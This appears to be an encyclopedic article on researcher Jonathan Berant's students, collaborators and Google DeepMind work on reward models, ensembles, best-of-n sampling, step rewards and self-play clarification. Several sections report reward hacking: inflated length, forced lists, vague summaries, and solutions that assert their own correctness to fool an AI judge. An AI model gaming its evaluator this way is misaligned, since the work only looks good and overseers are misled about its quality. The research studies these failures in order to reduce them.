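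The results cover 52 models, although 20 are snapshots of two small models at different stages of training. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78% on the misleading questions. That is well above the human score, but the models could see the whole sentence at once, which should have made misreading less likely. Within each family, larger models matched people more closely in which sentences were hard. There were exceptions, such as when the object was plausible and o1-preview did better on the garden-path version (68.0%) than on the reordered one (43.6%), the opposite of what people did.

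A model can make the same mistakes as people without reading as they do. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) compares how much people slow down at a difficult word with the probability a model assigns to that word. For every model tested, the difference in probability was too small to explain the human delay.

### Students and colleagues

According to the papers' acknowledgements, the annotator study and the work on feed-forward layers were part of Mor Geva's doctorate, and CommonsenseQA was part of Jonathan Herzig's. The acknowledgements do not name a supervisor, but Berant co-wrote all three papers and very probably supervised both students.

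Ori Yoran, the lead author of AssistantBench, names Berant as his adviser. Yoran says he started a master's thesis with Berant in 2020 and a doctorate in 2022, and that he won a Google PhD fellowship in 2024. His web page, which seems to date from about then, lists an internship at Meta's research laboratory, FAIR. He was also on the founding team of Alon Talmor's company, Ask-AI.

Berant has published with several other young researchers, though co-authorship does not prove that he supervised them:

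- Ben Bogin studied why models fail on new combinations of familiar parts. By 2024 he was at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington.
- Ohad Rubin built a language model that learns to look up earlier passages in a long document.
- Maor Ivgi adapted models trained on short texts to long ones.
- Ankit Gupta co-wrote the prize-winning *Never Train from Scratch*.
- Samuel Amouyal led the garden-path study and was at Tel Aviv University when it appeared.
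- Tomer Wolfson led work on Break, a 2020 collection of questions split into steps, which was a model for StrategyQA.

Three of Berant's senior collaborators also worked on Break: Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University, Matt Gardner of the Allen Institute, and Daniel Deutch, a Tel Aviv database researcher who won an ERC grant in the same year as Berant. Omer Levy, also at Tel Aviv, worked on the feed-forward study and on SCROLLS, a benchmark of long texts. Berant, Amir Globerson and two students developed a way to extract the facts a language model has learned and arrange them in a graph, and 82–92% of the extracted facts were correct. Aya Meltzer-Asscher, a linguist at Tel Aviv, contributed expertise on human reading to the garden-path study.

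### His views on universities and testing

In Hutchinson's February 2022 profile, Berant gave more detail on the work he thought universities should take up now that only companies could build the strongest models. One subject was bias. The annotator study was about the habits of a few paid writers, but he pointed out that web text has a similar problem. If it links women with nursing, "of course the models will absorb these biases." He also thought academics could help make sure that models "are deployed in a safe way". Two years later, he and his co-authors warned in the AssistantBench paper that even a very capable web agent must not reveal personal details or make transactions its user does not want.

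His complaint that trying to solve the Turing test "leads to deceit" reflects a wider lack of good ways to measure whether a machine understands language, which researchers call the evaluation crisis. If a machine ever mastered language, he asked, "How will we know that we got there?" His group's work shows why this is hard to answer. A system matched the human score on CommonsenseQA within three years of its release, but the annotator study had already found that a model can gain points on the test by learning how particular people write.

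## What has he worked on at Google DeepMind?

At Google, Berant has worked on training language models. During training, an automatic judge scores a model's answers, and the model can learn to score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes. His more recent papers are about how a model can learn when to look something up and when to ask users what they mean.

### Reward models and how they fail

A language model that has only learned to predict text often ignores instructions. Post-training is the further training that makes it helpful and reliable. In one common method, people read pairs of answers and mark the better one in each. They can't read every answer the model writes during training, so developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer answer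 1 to answer 2:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Developers can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model stays as it is but writes n answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It usually maximises

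average score − λ × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. A small λ lets the model move further.

Both methods favor answers with high scores, but an answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model misjudges it. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting such errors instead of answering better. For example, if people slightly prefer longer summaries, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model may then write summaries that are far too long.

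### "Helping or Herding?"

An obvious remedy is a reward model ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works. Berant is the last of the paper's twelve authors and one of its four core contributors.

They used three tasks. In TL;DR, the model summarises Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness it writes an assistant's next reply in a conversation. In XSum/NLI, it summarises news articles, and the reward model checks whether the article entails the summary. Berant had studied entailment for his doctorate.

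The reward models were versions of T5, a Google language model, in three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The team pretrained five copies of each size, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values and which texts it sees. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

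On familiar data, the 25 reward models performed almost equally well. The largest ones predicted people's choices between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But the models often picked different answers when selecting the best of many new ones. Two large models with different pretraining picked the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two with the same pretraining.

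Reward models with the same pretraining also shared more errors. When one reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average. Other models with the same pretraining scored those summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35.

The team therefore compared two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble share their pretraining and differ only in the fine-tuning seed, while those of a pretraining ensemble also differ in their pretraining. To combine the scores, the team tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement. The choice of method made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

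The table shows results for the largest reward models, combined by taking the mean. A larger T5 model judged the answers, and the win rate is how often it rated the new answer above one from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the table gives the judge's average score at the smallest λ.

| Task and method | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
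| TL;DR, best of 64 (win rate) | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, best of 32 (win rate) | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| TL;DR, reinforcement learning (score) | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| Helpfulness, reinforcement learning (score) | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.65 |

Ensembles helped in every row, and using members with different pretraining usually helped further, though the extra gain was tiny on TL;DR with reinforcement learning. On XSum/NLI, ensembles were only slightly better than single models, and those with different pretraining performed about as well as those without it.

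Reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models could make the language model considerably worse. On TL;DR, training on a single small reward model gave a score of −0.97 when λ was large and the language model could barely change, but −1.78 when λ was at its smallest. Pretraining ensembles of the same size reduced this decline but didn't prevent it, and their score fell from −0.34 at a moderately small λ to −0.82 at the smallest.

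The judge was trained on the same human choices as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those choices. Its ratings also favored the ensembles' results over those of single reward models, but they showed more reward hacking than the T5 judge's ratings did. No people rated the final answers, so the size of the gains is less certain than their direction.

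Ensembles did not help with errors that all their members shared. In a made-up example, three reward models score a bad answer 2.1, 1.5 and 1.8, and a good answer 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1. The bad answer has a higher mean (1.8 to 1.0) and even a higher minimum (1.5 to 0.9). If the first model alone were wrong, and the bad answer scored 2.1, −0.9 and −0.6, its mean would be 0.2 and the good answer would rank higher.

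Eisenstein and colleagues found this pattern in all three tasks:

- In Helpfulness, about half of the answers became lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists, whether people had preferred them or not.
- In TL;DR, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post.
- In XSum/NLI, summaries became short and left out numbers, since a vague summary is less likely to contradict the article.

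The reward models in an ensemble tend to give different scores to borderline answers similar to those in their training data. But reinforcement learning can lead the language model to produce answers that are very different from that data and that all the reward models score wrongly in the same way.

### Later evidence on ensembles

Earlier in 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues had argued that ensembles are effective at reducing reward hacking. They used artificial preference labels, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human ones and also looked for specific hacks in the finished models.

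*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026) supports the more cautious view. In it, Rentschler and Roberts trained a small language model on school mathematics problems without showing it the answers. Another model, or the same one, read each solution and was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward depended on how likely it was to reply "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then the solutions were full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

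Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the judgments of four evaluators from different developers, which should differ more than copies of T5 with different seeds. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. This test doesn't directly repeat the Google experiment, because one of the four evaluators was the model in training, and all were general language models answering a question rather than reward models trained on human preferences. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the problems worked better than adding evaluators and largely prevented the collapse.

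In a follow-up, Berant and his Google colleagues found that an ensemble can do more when its designers know which error to expect. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) starts from a weakness in direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on pairs of answers without a reward model. DPO only requires the preferred answer to become more likely relative to the rejected one, so in theory both can become very unlikely while the model writes something that appears nowhere in the data.

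Their alternative, distillation, is to train a reward model and then train the language model to match the differences between the reward model's scores. These differences are finite, so the language model isn't trained to make one answer infinitely more likely than another. To test this, the team made sets of summary pairs in which the share of pairs where the longer summary was preferred ranged from 20% to 80%. The judge tended to prefer longer summaries, so sets that favoured short ones were misleading. On those sets, distillation beat DPO, and the best method generally used five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias. The language model often ended up matching one whose bias was the opposite of the bias in its own data.

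This worked because the team knew length was the problem. An ensemble made from different stages of one reward model's training brought no gain. On ordinary assistant data without an added bias, the five-model method had a small advantage over DPO, winning 49.7% of comparisons and losing 46.9%.

### How far does best-of-n move a model?

Researchers often compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning by plotting the reward each method gains against its KL. For best-of-n, they had usually calculated the KL with this formula, using natural logarithms:

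KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this formula gives only an upper limit. Their simplest example is a model with two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with a probability of one half. With n = 64, the formula gives 3.17. But even if best-of-n chose the good answer every time, the KL would be only log 2, or 0.69. The formula is accurate when every answer is so unlikely that the model almost never writes the same one twice, as with long texts. For short answers it can be far too high, so they propose a better estimate based on the probability of the chosen answer.

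The paper also shows that best-of-n beats an ordinary answer from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as scored by the reward model that does the choosing. If no scores tie, the n candidates and the ordinary answer are all equally likely to come first, so the ordinary one wins one time in n + 1. For n = 64, the limit is 98.5%. In "Helping or Herding?", where a different model judged the summaries, a single large reward model reached only 85.3%, which shows how much of the apparent gain can depend on which model does the judging.

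### Scoring steps of reasoning

A reward model can score the finished solution to a mathematics problem or each step in it. Step scores give the model being trained more information about where it went wrong, but they are expensive to collect from people. Earlier methods that scored steps automatically had improved on scoring the finished solution by only 1–2%.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a step's score should measure progress, meaning how much the step changes the chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose a step in one attempt lowers that chance from 60% to 55%, while a step in another raises it from 30% to 50%. Scoring only by the chance of success would favor the first attempt, even though its step made success less likely. Their method also gives the second attempt credit for the 20-point rise.

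A separate model, the prover, estimates these chances by trying to finish the solution from each point. Its results don't distinguish good steps from useless ones if it is so strong that it succeeds after either, or so weak that it fails after either. A prover somewhat weaker than the model being trained can still help that model.

Like SEMPRE, the method needs only the final answers, but it can distinguish useful steps from useless ones. In a search over possible solutions, it was over 8% more accurate than scoring finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, it improved accuracy by over 6%, and the model needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Berant co-advised the project with Aviral Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind.

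### Collaborative self-play

A useful assistant should know when it can answer from memory, when it needs to search and when it is only guessing. Writing training examples for this is difficult because the right choice depends on what the particular model knows. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, instead had copies of one model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, play a cooperative game:

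1. An asker with no search tool receives a question and passes it to two helpers.
2. One helper can search Wikipedia and the other PubMed, a database of medical research. Each decides whether to search, then gives an answer and marks it as confident or as a guess.
3. The asker sees both answers and their markings, but not which helper wrote which, and gives a final answer.
4. The whole group receives one reward, the accuracy of the final answer minus a small cost for each search.

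In one example, the question is where most of the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from. One helper searches and confidently names the Forges de Pompey, a French ironworks. The other guesses Australia and marks it as a guess, so the asker can tell which answer to trust. If both had sounded confident, the asker would have had no way to tell which answer was better. The reward therefore encourages helpers to express their confidence honestly, although it doesn't score honesty directly.

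The team also analysed a simplified version with game theory. Suppose searching gives one helper an 80% chance of being right and the other 30%, guessing gives either of them 25%, and a search carries a penalty equivalent to 10 points. The only stable outcome is for the first helper to search and the second to guess and say so. If the tools are about equally good, there may be two stable outcomes, and confidence no longer shows which helper has the better tool.

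To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, the team played each question 32 times, found the sequence of actions with the best average reward, and trained the model on the best game that used that sequence. They then tested the model alone, with one search tool. The table compares it with the original model, which had only instructions and examples. The F1 scores here measure word overlap with the correct answer.

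| Search tool | Questions | Searches before → after | F1 before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Biomedical | 98% → 23% | 57.7 → 56.8 |
| Wikipedia | Biomedical | 97% → 18% | 42.3 → 53.8 |
| PubMed | General | 98% → 19% | 11.2 → 23.5 |
| Wikipedia | General | 99.5% → 48% | 33.8 → 32.1 |

The trained model did almost as well with far fewer searches when it had the right tool, and much better when it had the wrong one because it no longer relied on irrelevant results. But searching less can also lower scores. The score with Wikipedia fell from 52.1 to 43.4 on a set of questions about obscure subjects that was not used in training.

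When the team revealed the helpers' identities to the asker during training, accuracy hardly changed, but the model's confidence became a much worse guide to whether it was right. The asker could learn to trust the PubMed helper on medicine regardless of its stated confidence, so training did less to encourage the helpers to mark guesses honestly. Training directly on which answers were right and wrong gave the most reliable confidence, but the resulting model searched too little on the obscure questions and scored only 37.3.

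### When should a model ask what you mean?

In December 2025, Berant published a paper as first author that applied self-play to ambiguous questions. For example, "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?" could refer to the men's or the women's team. An assistant can guess, answer for both or ask which one the user means. A driver using voice control may not want a long answer, and another user may be annoyed by a clarifying question.

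Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, turned these preferences into numbers that the assistant sees before it responds. One model plays the user, who knows the intended meaning, and another plays the assistant. The reward is

R = accuracy − α × (clarifying questions) − β × (words in the answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. If asking a clarifying question would raise the expected accuracy by 10 points, it is worth asking when α is 2 but not when α is 20. The team trained Gemma 2 on conversations with different values of α and β, again choosing actions that worked well on average. They allowed one clarifying question per conversation.

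The average reward on ambiguous general-knowledge questions rose from −34.5 to 6.6. Most of this gain came from avoiding unnecessary questions and long answers, since always giving one direct answer already scored 1.3. Choosing the best actions with hindsight would have scored 15.8. The trained model scored 54.3 on ambiguous questions about financial documents, compared with 45.5 for always asking first.

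The team also gave the general-knowledge task to two larger Google models without training them for it. The table shows how often each model asked a clarifying question.

| Cost of asking (α) | Trained Gemma 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.8% | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 42.7% | 34.2% | 29.8% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 49.6% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked clarifying questions more often as the penalty for asking increased. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted in the right direction, but it gave several answers at once in more than half of cases, even when the penalty for length was high. Both were more accurate than the trained Gemma model because they had more factual knowledge, but they received lower rewards on ambiguous questions. On clear questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a higher reward than Gemma (51.8 compared with 31.4).

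The trained model was better at adjusting how often it asked a question or gave several answers than at choosing when to do so. When α rose from 0 to 20, its changes in whether to ask, compared with the best possible changes, had an F1 of 0.47 on general-knowledge questions and 0.60 on financial ones. For giving several answers, the figures were only 0.12 and 0.19. The experiments used a simulated user and gave the model the costs directly. A real assistant would have to work out what each person prefers, which Berant and colleagues leave for future work.

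### Colleagues at Google

Jacob Eisenstein co-authored all six of these Google papers, and Adam Fisch co-authored all but the one on best-of-n. Alekh Agarwal and Chirag Nagpal worked on the four about rewards and best-of-n, and Ahmad Beirami worked on three of those. Peter Shaw contributed to "Helping or Herding?" and the distillation paper, and was first author on the 2023 paper about operating a computer from the pixels on its screen. Mirella Lapata worked on both self-play papers.

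According to dblp, Berant, Eisenstein, Fisch and Agarwal also wrote a 2025 paper with Anastasios Angelopoulos on evaluating AI models at the lowest cost. A 2026 revision of the clarification paper lists Berant under Google Research, while Eisenstein and Fisch remain under Google DeepMind.
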